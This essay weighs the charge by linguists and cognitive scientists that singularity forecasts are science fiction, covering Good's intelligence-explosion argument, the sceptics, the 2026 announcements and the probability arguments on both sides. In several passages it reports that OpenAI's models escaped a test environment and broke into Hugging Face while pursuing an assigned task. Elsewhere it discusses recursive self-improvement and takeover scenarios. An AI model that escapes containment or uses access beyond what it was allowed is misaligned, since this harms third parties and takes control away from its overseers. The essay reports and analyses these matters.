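# The charge that singularity predictions are science fiction: the case made by linguists and cognitive scientists, and the forecasters' replies

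## What do singularity forecasts claim, and who calls them science fiction?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence causes change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. In most versions the cause is superintelligence, a system that far surpasses the best humans at practically all intellectual work. The idea has had serious advocates since the 1960s, but it appeared earlier in fiction. John W. Campbell described something like it in "The Last Evolution", a magazine story from 1932. Forecasters give the event a substantial probability, or at least defend the reasoning behind it. Sceptics deny that there is good reason to expect it, and several of the best known study language or the mind, among them Noam Chomsky, Steven Pinker and Emily Bender. A sceptic may find today's AI useful or harmful, since neither opinion settles whether a singularity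 will happen.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The argument at the root of most forecasts comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and reasoned in two steps:

1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than any human engineer could.
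2. The new machine would be a better designer still, and would produce a better one again. Intelligence would race away from the human level in what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

AI researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement: an AI system helps to build its more capable successor, which then does the same.

Step 1 almost follows from the definition, so a critic can attack it only by doubting the definition, for instance by denying that "all the intellectual activities" lie on one scale along which a machine could overtake us. Step 2 needs the further assumption that the gains do not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. If the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, every machine designs a better one, yet the total gain never reaches 20. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow,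 but the two steps do not justify that certainty. The argument is also conditional on somebody building the first such machine, and it gives no reason to expect one by any particular date.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, popularized the word "singularity". Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, quotes his 1993 description of it as "the point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge agreed with Good that machines of greater than human intelligence would create still more intelligent ones, but he was more interested in people's inability to foresee life after the singularity. He thought science fiction could not properly portray it, because novelists could not think the thoughts of characters much cleverer than any human and so could not write them convincingly.

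Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, adopted the term for his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*. He argued that technology improves exponentially, and that whenever one technology runs into a barrier, another takes over and continues the trend. He extrapolated this trend to predict that machine intelligence would far exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2045. Kurzweil also expected people to merge with the machines through brain implants and nanotechnology, which neither of Good's steps requires.

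Eliezer Yudkowsky, himself a forecaster, pointed out in 2007 that these versions do not reinforce one another. Kurzweil extends a steady curve past the arrival of superhuman machines. But if Good is right, the curve should bend sharply upwards at that point, and if Vinge is right, nobody can predict its course from there. A lasting stall in chip improvement would badly damage Kurzweil's case but leave Good's more or less intact, since a machine might improve its successors through better software alone. Decades of smooth, foreseeable progress would support Kurzweil's version and count against Vinge's.

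### Large language models

The present dispute centres on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which did not exist when Good, Vinge and Kurzweil wrote. A language model is a neural network, in practice a very long list of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Given "She filled the kettle and made a pot of", it might assign 0.85 to "tea" and 0.10 to "coffee".

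During training, an algorithm runs the network over real text and computes a penalty at each position, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the word that came next. If that word was "tea", the penalty in this example is about 0.16. If the network had assigned "tea" a probability of only 0.05, the penalty would have been about 3.0. The algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of words. To produce text, the finished model picks a probable next word, appends it, and repeats.

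Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer and solutions that pass a check, such as a program that runs correctly. They also connect it to software that lets it execute code, read the result and try again. A model in such a loop is called an "agent" and can work on a task for hours. Sceptics tend to focus on text prediction, while forecasters tend to focus on the later training and the agents. Agents link these models to Good's argument because writing and testing code is a large part of building AI.

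### The sceptics

In 2008, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked a group of scientists and technologists about the singularity. Pinker, a linguist and cognitive scientist, wrote, "There is not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity." He added that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely.

The phrase "science fiction" is mostly attributed to Noam Chomsky, whose work in the 1950s reshaped linguistics. Danaylov (2013), in *Noam Chomsky on AI*, subtitled his podcast interview with Chomsky "The Singularity is Science Fiction!" The passage he quotes from Chomsky does not include that phrase, so it may be Danaylov's own summary. In the passage, Chomsky treats a computer program as a kind of theory, asks whether anyone can design "a theory of being smart", and answers, "We're eons away from doing that." On another occasion, an interviewer asked whether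 the singularity was among the top threats to human survival, and Chomsky replied that he had "been listening to this for 60 years" (Truthdig, *Noam Chomsky Is Sick of Hearing About the Robot Takeover*). He also pointed out that Alan Turing, who devised the test of machine conversation, thought the question of whether machines think was too meaningless to discuss.

"The whole singularity stuff, that's preposterous," the philosopher Daniel Dennett told *The Guardian* in 2017. "It distracts us from much more pressing problems." He was more worried that people would come to depend on AI tools and give them more authority than they deserve.

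*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and reach superintelligence within a few years. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats his original judgement of it: "It's a work of fiction, not a work of science". He did allow the scenario "some very small probability". He also doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, will arrive this decade.

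Three others focus less on the singularity itself than on the picture of intelligence behind it. Bender, a computational linguist, co-wrote the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whose title is now the standard shorthand for the view that language models recombine text without understanding it. She has since argued that talk of all-powerful future machines distracts from the harm companies do with present ones. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who works on analogy and abstraction, published *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* the same year. One fallacy it identifies is the belief that success at a narrow task is a first step on a continuous path to general intelligence. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik co-wrote the 2025 *Science* article "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies". It classes the models with writing, print and libraries, as ways of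 passing on what people already know, and argues against seeing them as developing minds.

### Five claims that people run together

Calling a prediction "science fiction" can mean that it could never come true, or only that nobody has shown it will. Sceptics and their opponents often switch between these meanings, so it helps to distinguish them.

Few of the seven people above claim that a singularity is impossible. Pinker wrote about whether there is reason to believe in one, Chomsky wrote about how far off it is, and Marcus conceded that it has a small probability. The stronger claim comes from writers such as Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves and who titled a 2012 essay "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen". The table shows the claim that best fits each sceptic, but most make more than one, and placing Bender, Mitchell and Gopnik required some interpretation.

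| Claim about the singularity | Who makes it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It is impossible | Modis | One real case, or a flaw in the supposed barrier |
| The forecasts lack support | Pinker, Dennett, Marcus | Measurements that bear on Good's second step |
| It is far off | Chomsky, Marcus, Mitchell | Machines that reach the agreed milestones soon |
| The terms are ill-defined | Chomsky, Bender, Mitchell, Gopnik | A definition precise enough for both sides to test |
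| It is a distraction | Dennett, Bender | A sizeable probability of its happening |

It is hard to maintain both that "superintelligence" has no clear meaning and that it is centuries away. Chomsky seems to say both, but he can be read as consistent, with his "eons" referring to how far we are from a *theory* of intelligence that would explain how people think. On this reading, he regards the question of whether a machine thinks as empty. A forecaster can accept this and reply that Good's argument depends on a machine that designs better machines, whether or not anyone understands how it does so.

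The charge of distraction is not enough by itself either. If a singularity had even a one-in-ten chance of arriving within a decade, some preparation would be prudent, and critics could complain only that the subject got too large a share of attention. Dennett's charge that the idea "distracts us" therefore depends on his claim that it is "preposterous". Bender's version is somewhat stronger, because the present harms she points to are real whatever the future holds, but it too has to assume that the forecast deserves little weight.

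The charge therefore rests mainly on two claims, lack of support and lack of definition. The complaint about definitions is more fundamental because it threatens step 1 of Good's argument. If general intelligence is not a quantity that a machine can have more of, "far surpass" has no settled meaning and there is nothing that could increase in an intelligence explosion.

### The declarations of 2026

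For most of its history this dispute was about the future, but in 2026 several people who run technology companies announced that the singularity had begun. Elon Musk said so in January, according to Kahn, and posted it again on 22 July. Three days later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had been more guarded in May, when he placed humanity "in the foothills". In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, but conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

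Altman's statement is weaker than it sounds. In the same interview, quoted in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he described progress along an exponential curve with no single tipping point, a view closer to Kurzweil's than to Good's. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, compares the remark with Altman's 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", where Altman wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code with no human help.

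The first objections came from people who take superintelligence seriously. Shivam relays comments to *Business Insider* from three of them, all of whom have warned for years about machines that outstrip human control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman himself believed the threshold had passed, since Altman expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity." The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems still cannot keep learning.

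Days before Altman spoke, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was no singularity, because the AI had not set its own goals or shown that it could sustain itself. He is right about the incident, in which the models were pursuing a task people had given them, but Good's argument does not require a machine with its own goals. It applies equally to a machine that designs better machines because an engineer told it to.

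The Collisons' evidence came from Stripe's business. The company told Kahn that new sign-ups had risen by 50% in a year and that incorporations through its company-formation service had more than doubled. These figures suggest that AI tools make it much easier to start a firm, but they have little to do with runaway self-improvement. Stripe could also count and chart the change, so it is hardly what Vinge meant by a new reality.

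Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the most considered case in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Bangkok on 17 October. "The singularity is here," he told the audience, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). Clark (2026) was slightly more cautious when he introduced the text in his newsletter, *Import AI 477*, where he wrote of "the early stages". Following Vinge, he defined the singularity as the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that people struggle to follow. Reuters, in a report carried by Report.az's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), instead explained the word as AI development outpacing human control. These conditions are different, since a company could publish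 proofs faster than mathematicians can read them and still be able to switch off the model that writes them.

There is some evidence for a singularity as Clark defines it. In October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn notes that people may need months or even years to work through the proofs. But Clark still placed Good's loop in the future. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he thinks full recursive self-improvement is "more likely" to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, his earlier estimate.

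His economic numbers are also modest compared with the older literature. In the extreme scenario he presented, from a model by Anthropic's economists, American output grows a little over 9% a year, from $30.77 trillion now to about $44 trillion in 2030. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but the economist Robin Hanson once estimated that if a transition to superhuman intelligence were comparable to the farming and industrial revolutions, the world economy would double at least every quarter.

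Musk, Altman and Clark all have a stake in companies that sell AI, and Marcus calls documents like *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for such firms. The suspicion that forecasts serve as marketing is fair, though it applies more to some speakers than others. Clark asked governments for "unusual and serious rules" in his lecture, and he describes himself as both a narrator of AI progress and one of the people causing it.

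The claims grew stronger in November, when Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote, "Superintelligence is arriving." Common Dreams reported his post and the reactions to it. Days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was found with Claude's help and has not yet been verified. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied to Wang that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lay in the people who control the technology. Her reply combines a flat denial with the older charge that talk of superintelligence is a distraction.

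A report from METR, an independent group that measures what AI systems can do, bears more directly on Good's second step than anything else published that autumn. According to The Business Times' opinion column *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year before. Extra computing power could not account for the change, and the column attributes it to AI that had become better at helping Anthropic improve its models. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded by moving its forecast five months earlier. It had previously postponed the forecast, a change that Marcus greeted as the end of a fantasy. If METR's estimate holds up, AI has begun to speed up AI development at one company, but a near-doubling of pace over one year cannot show whether each gain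 will lead to another of similar size.

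## Is "science fiction" an argument?

Sceptics use "science fiction" to make several different complaints, so the charge is harder to answer than a measurement like METR's, which other researchers can check. Some mean that the singularity exists only in people's imaginations. Others mean that novelists thought of it first, that the prediction depends on too many things going right, or that the people who make it stand to profit.

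### Imagining a future

Pinker supported his 2008 verdict in *IEEE Spectrum* by listing futures he had grown up with that had never arrived: domed cities, jet-pack commuting, underwater cities, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars. He added that processing power was not "pixie dust" that would solve every problem.

He is right that being able to picture something is no evidence for it, and probability theory shows why. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. People enjoy stories about superhuman machines and would presumably write them whether or not such machines were coming. If the chance of finding such stories in a bookshop is 0.95 in both cases, the ratio of the two chances is 1, and finding them leaves the odds unchanged. A reader who gave the singularity a 10% chance before reading one of Vinge's novels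 should still give it 10% afterward.

But if the stories would exist whether or not a singularity is coming, their existence also cannot make one less likely. Calling a forecast science fiction counts against it only if futures from fiction fail more often than other forecasts do. Pinker's list seems meant to suggest that they do.

Pinker picked his five examples because they failed, so they can't give a base rate, which is the share of cases in a class that turn out a given way. To get one, he would have to define the class first, say every invention that popular magazines promised in 1960, and then count the hits as well as the misses. If the magazines made fifty promises, five known failures are compatible with any success rate from zero to 90%. The writer Virginia Postrel asks why people who miss the promised future don't appreciate the microwave ovens, synthetic fibres and artificial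 hips that were part of it. Her answer is glamour. A robot maid might improve your life but would leave you the same person, whereas flight promises escape and transformation. This partly supports Pinker, since few predictions promise more transformation than the singularity, and people may believe glamorous predictions too easily. But that remains a guess until somebody counts the hits and misses.

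Pinker's later examples have the same weakness. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he cited the numbers "1984" and "2001" as reminders of how often events refute dark predictions about technology. He also recalled that in 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned a class of graduate students not to work on speech recognition, because government surveillance was its only conceivable use. Weizenbaum's dystopian prediction failed because speech recognition has other uses, but the technology did arrive, and most phones now have it.

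Asking why a particular predicted future failed to arrive is more informative. Engineers at Bell flew a man with a rocket pack in 1961, but the fuel lasted only about 20 seconds. A nuclear car would need very heavy shielding, and few people have any reason to live under water. A sceptic who wants to argue that self-improving machines will fail too has to name a corresponding obstacle, such as gains that shrink from one generation to the next. The argument is then about that obstacle rather than the earlier failed predictions.

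Sceptics can also rely on imagination. An essay published by Persuasion in 2026 calls runaway superintelligence a familiar "trope of science fiction" and suggests, as a test, replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" to notice how much more plausible the sentence seems. But Pinker told people not to trust that sort of impression. The essay's better arguments, about whether anyone can measure intelligence and whether self-improvement levels off, don't depend on the comparison with fiction.

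### An idea from novelists

Campbell's "The Last Evolution" described machines designing better machines 33 years before Good's paper. Just after introducing the intelligence explosion, Good remarked that people seldom made the point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." An essay in Prospect in autumn 2026 traces the idea of a threat from artificial beings back further, through Karel Čapek's play *RUR* (1920) and Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) to *Frankenstein* (1818).

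Someone who rejects a claim because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because it explains how benzene behaves. Good ideas can also come from fiction. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, which the physicist Leo Szilard read in 1932, a year before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. One success doesn't establish a base rate, and neither do the five failures Pinker lists, but it shows that a fictional origin doesn't rule an idea out.

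The link between science fiction and the forecast is also less direct than it looks. Čapek's robots are factory-made workers who rebel, and they cannot build more of themselves after a character burns the formula. *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films are also about creations that turn on people. These stories may explain why people dread intelligent machines, but they explain much less about the claim that such machines would speed up their own development, the part of the forecast that Good argued for.

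Vinge wrote both forecasts and fiction, including the 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, and the two are easy to tell apart because only the forecasts can be checked against events. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) repeated those dates and still considered the singularity the most likely outcome for the near future, short of a catastrophe. By 2031 readers will know whether it came within that period.

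An idea's origin does matter when a story is somebody's only reason for believing it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complained that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first reply was about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He wrote that people treat the films as a historical case, as if the war with the machines had happened on another planet, even though they don't take them for prophecy. He caught himself doing the same when someone argued from *Marooned in Realtime* that brain implants would not add much intelligence, since the most advanced traveller in the book did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the traveller had lost most of his hardware, and only then noticed that he was using a fictional character's misfortunes as evidence.

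If films can produce a belief in this way, the number of people who hold it is weak evidence that it is true. Pinker made a similar point in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, calling the punishment of technological hubris an archetype of Western fiction and counting more than 250 films about the end of the world. The writer Émile Torres replied, in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, that scientific warnings only sound like prophecies and rest on entirely different foundations. Torres is right about climate change, where the warnings rest on measurements. But Torres also lists misaligned superintelligence, and Pinker disputes whether forecasts about it are as well founded.

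*IEEE Spectrum*'s own writers suspected that a wish, rather than a fear, lay behind singularity predictions. The magazine's *Waiting for the Rapture* compared the hope of uploading one's mind into a computer with humanity's old longing to escape death, and repeated the nickname "the rapture of the geeks". That longing may well explain why Kurzweil's version of the singularity is popular, but it has less bearing on Good's, which doesn't promise anyone a longer life.

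Stories can also change what people build. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", from the early 1960s, the world's telephone network becomes conscious and starts breaking things. According to Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, later credited the story as an inspiration. People did build a worldwide network, but as far as anyone can tell it has not become conscious.

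### Detailed stories and long arguments

A story needs details, which make an outcome seem more likely even though they make it less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, yet the average estimates were 0.47% for the pair and 0.14% for the suspension. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made the combination easier to believe.

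Arguments with many necessary steps can mislead in the same way. Suppose that a forecast needs five things to happen, and that each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

A reader who agrees with each step may well accept the conclusion, even though it is twice as likely to be false as true.

Pinker made this complaint in a 2023 email exchange that Hanania published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* reproduces a passage in which he said that people who fear AI as an existential threat add "one dubious assumption after another", and that the deduction "exponentiates our ignorance with each link". "Exponentiates" is almost literally correct, because *n* steps that each have probability *p* have a joint probability of *p* to the power *n*.

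But Pinker was objecting to forecasts of catastrophe, which require more steps than a forecast of a singularity. For Good's explosion, somebody must build the first machine, the machine must improve on its own design, and the gains must not shrink too fast. If each step has a 0.8 chance, the chance of all three is 0.51. A forecast of human extinction also requires at least that the machines act against people and that people fail to stop them. With five steps, the chance falls to 0.33. Pinker's objection therefore weakens Yudkowsky's warnings more than it weakens Good's argument.

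Multiplying probabilities can also make an outcome look too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump's win does not prove that estimate wrong, but Yudkowsky later used the case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to judge each stage by how things look today, when they should assume that the earlier stages have already succeeded. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. Likewise, anyone estimating whether a machine could design its successor's successor should assume that it has already designed one successor better than human engineers could.

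The result also depends heavily on the probability guessed for each step. Five steps at 0.9 each give 0.59, and five at 0.6 give 0.08. A sceptic and a forecaster who differ by a seemingly modest amount at each step will end up far apart, and neither can cite the arithmetic as support for their guesses.

The forecasters' main reply is that an outcome may have more than one route to it. If two independent routes each have a 0.33 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

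1 − (0.67 × 0.67) ≈ 0.55.

Vinge allowed for this when he wrote that people might "create (or become)" creatures of superhuman intelligence, since enhanced brains could get there even if AI stalled. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio built both considerations into a formula for the risk of catastrophe from AI:

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)].

Here the catastrophe requires A and at least one of B and C, and D would prevent it. If the probability of A is 0.8, of B and C 0.5 each, and of D 0.2, the probability of the catastrophe is 0.48. Without C, it would be 0.32.

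The reply is sound, but 0.55 is probably too high, because the routes are not independent. If two five-step routes share their first four steps, the chance of reaching the outcome by either is about 0.39, only slightly better than 0.33. Most current forecasts share a stage in which AI systems take over the work of AI researchers. If that doesn't happen, nearly all of these forecasts fail, and few forecasters now expect brain implants to compensate.

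The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, writing in the same *IEEE Spectrum* report as Pinker, had nearly the opposite complaint. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) found the story too simple because it gets to a singularity by following exponential growth to its logical conclusion. Simplicity is an arithmetical advantage, since fewer assumptions can fail. But a forecast that rests on one assumption depends entirely on whether that assumption is true, which counting steps can't establish.

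Forecasters have conceded much of the charge about stories. Yudkowsky argued that a story is never a rational attempt at analysis, because stories do not use probability distributions. His example was a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20%, and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. A novelist has to choose one weapon and cannot write "I don't know". He also called the plot of *The Matrix* a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim, and one this specific needs about 100 bits before it deserves belief. Someone who opens the discussion by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped nearly all of that evidence.

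By this standard, the exact events of *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form, were always very unlikely to happen, so the case for it has to rest on the broader outcome. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also included an invented takeover story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though they offered it as only one of many ways events could go. Writing forecasts as stories has some merit, because a writer who has to say what happens in which month gives critics something to check, while a vague forecast can go for decades without being contradicted.

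### The people who tell the story

*The AI Con* (2025), by Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work on Google's Ethical AI team, makes the fullest case that such stories serve the people who tell them. The book opens with a meeting in late 2023 at which Charles Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, asked a group of AI researchers and executives for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such estimates "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". The spread of the answers gives this claim some support, since people working from the same data would be unlikely to disagree by that much. Bender and Hanna suspect that part of the appeal is that powerful people get to picture themselves as heroes.

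In passages quoted by Religion News Service, they also give a commercial motive for some of the warnings. They accept that some signatories of public statements about AI risk are sincere, but say that others, such as Musk and Altman, advertise the danger of their systems to "hype their power" and attract investment. Their slogan is "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster", where a booster is someone who promises that AI will bring great benefits. Fear clearly can sell AI products. A recent Super Bowl commercial for Amazon's Alexa+ showed the assistant killing the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways, and Amazon presumably expected the commercial to increase sales.

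A motive for making a claim does not make it false, though, and the claim still has to be checked against the evidence. Both sides can argue from motive. Pinker (2019), in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, said that Torres's career depended on the threat from AI, which may be true but answers none of Torres's objections. Commercial motives also cannot explain where the idea came from, because Good had no AI company to promote in 1965.

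Motive does matter when someone asks others to take their word for a claim. Suppose a chief executive would announce a coming singularity with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false. The announcement multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises a 10% estimate to about 14%. An employee who risks their career by speaking up might do so with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. That multiplies the odds by 6 and raises a 10% estimate to 40%. These numbers are invented, but the executive's word deserves less weight than the employee's.

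The behaviour of laboratory staff is some evidence against the theory that these predictions are marketing. In July 2026 many employees of AI laboratories called for AI development to be paced. That autumn Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. People who want a higher share price do not usually ask their employer to go slower, though a leading company could gain from a slowdown that also held back its rivals.

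Prospect answers that technology companies have promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. That is quite possible, since colleagues share offices, reading and friends, and a thousand worried employees are therefore nowhere near a thousand independent witnesses. But a critic who calls these employees sincere and mistaken has dropped the charge of a con, at least against them, and then has to show where their reasoning goes wrong.

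Part of Bender and Hanna's case depends on AI products being able to do very little, and this part is now dated. Eye magazine notes that their book went to press in late 2024, and a hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, says the book's description of AI fits the systems of 2020. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it is hard to argue that companies invent all the dangers for investors, although the break-in showed abilities far short of superintelligence.

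Critics can argue that talk of doom distracts from present harms without questioning anyone's motives. Bender and Hanna contrast the senators' talk of doom with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters in 2020 because a facial recognition system had matched his driving-licence photo to footage of another man. Detroit police also held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after another false match. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues in the Prospect essay that regulators who plan for "a future fantasy" will "lose sight of where the real power lies".

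In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of the far future crowds out concern about present harms. In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a threat to human existence. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned people more than catastrophe did throughout. However, the experiments measured public opinion, while Stilgoe is worried about regulators, who have time to pass only so many rules in a year.

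## Is intelligence something a machine can have more of?

Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to say what a machine would have more of afterwards, even if they have no financial stake in the prediction and science fiction hasn't influenced them. Pinker doubts that there is a good answer. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that nothing inside it corresponds to a general amount of intelligence. If he is right, a forecaster who calls a machine "far more intelligent" than a person also has to specify which problems it would solve better.

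### One intelligence for every goal

Pinker's fullest statement of this view came out of a long email exchange about GPT-3, an early large language model. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works mainly on quantum computing, published it with a reply on his blog, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Aaronson was about to spend a year at OpenAI studying the theory of AI safety.

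In the essay, Pinker called the concept of general intelligence "meaningless". He complained that most descriptions of AGI are either circular, like "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical, like a power to solve any problem. He suggested defining intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Whether a basketball strategy is intelligent then depends on whether the team is trying to win or lose, and may depend on whether it plays under professional or college rules. Pinker concluded that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". He expected "just better and better gadgets", and saw no reason to care whether the best self-driving car would also make a good babysitter.

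His definition still allows for more and less, since one system can be better than another at attaining a given goal in a given environment. The difficulty is how to combine all those separate abilities into one. Pinker wrote that no logician had ever outlined a model of what general intelligence would consist of, but the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published one in 2007. They scored an agent π by adding up its performance over every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

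Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

V is the reward the agent can expect to earn in the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program, 1/1,024.

Nobody can compute this score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. The weights also depend on the programming language, and a different language can reverse the order of two agents. Giving every environment the same weight can leave agents tied. Suppose one forecaster always predicts that tomorrow's weather will match today's, and another always predicts that it will change. There are four possible two-day sequences of sun and rain, and each forecaster is right about two of them. The first does better in practice only because real weather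 tends to persist. Legg and Hutter showed that a general scale is possible, but Pinker can reply that it depends on somebody's choice of how much each environment counts.

### Trade-offs and first steps

Gopnik goes further and denies that even people have general intelligence. She thinks minds have many capacities, some of which work against each other. Her main example is the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Children try odd things and take unlikely explanations seriously, while adults act efficiently on what they already believe. In a 2014 experiment, she, Christopher Lucas and two colleagues showed preschool children and adults a box that lit up when the right blocks were on it. When the evidence suggested that the box needed two blocks together, the children worked this out more readily than the adults, who tended to assume single blocks turned it on.

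A trade-off like this means that no single mind is best for a given amount of effort, but a system with more resources can still do better at both exploring and exploiting. Suppose a learner has 10 hours, and its scores for exploring and exploiting equal the hours it spends on each. It can score (10, 0), (5, 5) or (0, 10), and none of these beats another on both counts. A learner that does 30 hours' work in the same time can score (15, 15), which beats all three on both. Some trade-offs are harder to avoid. For example, a mind that is open to strange hypotheses will also fall for more coincidences. But a computer, unlike a four-year-old, can run one copy of a program in each mode and compare the results.

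In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell argues against the assumption that narrow successes lead to general intelligence. Developers and journalists had greeted the chess computer Deep Blue, and later GPT-3, as steps towards general AI. Mitchell took her reply from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Dreyfus and Mitchell saw common sense, which people use constantly and rarely notice, as the obstacle to general AI.

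Another of the four fallacies in Mitchell's paper is the idea that intelligence is all in the brain. She argued that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires and a body, and that it is far from clear that anyone can separate a "pure" intelligence from these and then increase it. This is a reason to doubt that machines will think as people do, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could do the same work differently. Pinker himself allowed for that possibility when he pointed out that aeroplanes don't fly like birds.

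The monkey comparison works because a climber can go no higher than the top of the tree, and climbing has nothing in common with rocketry. It suits Deep Blue, which could only play chess. A present-day language model translates, writes programs and answers legal questions with the same network, so it is harder to describe as a narrow system mistaken for a general one. Mitchell's argument leaves open where progress will stop, though the breadth of these models does not show that it will reach superintelligence.

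### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

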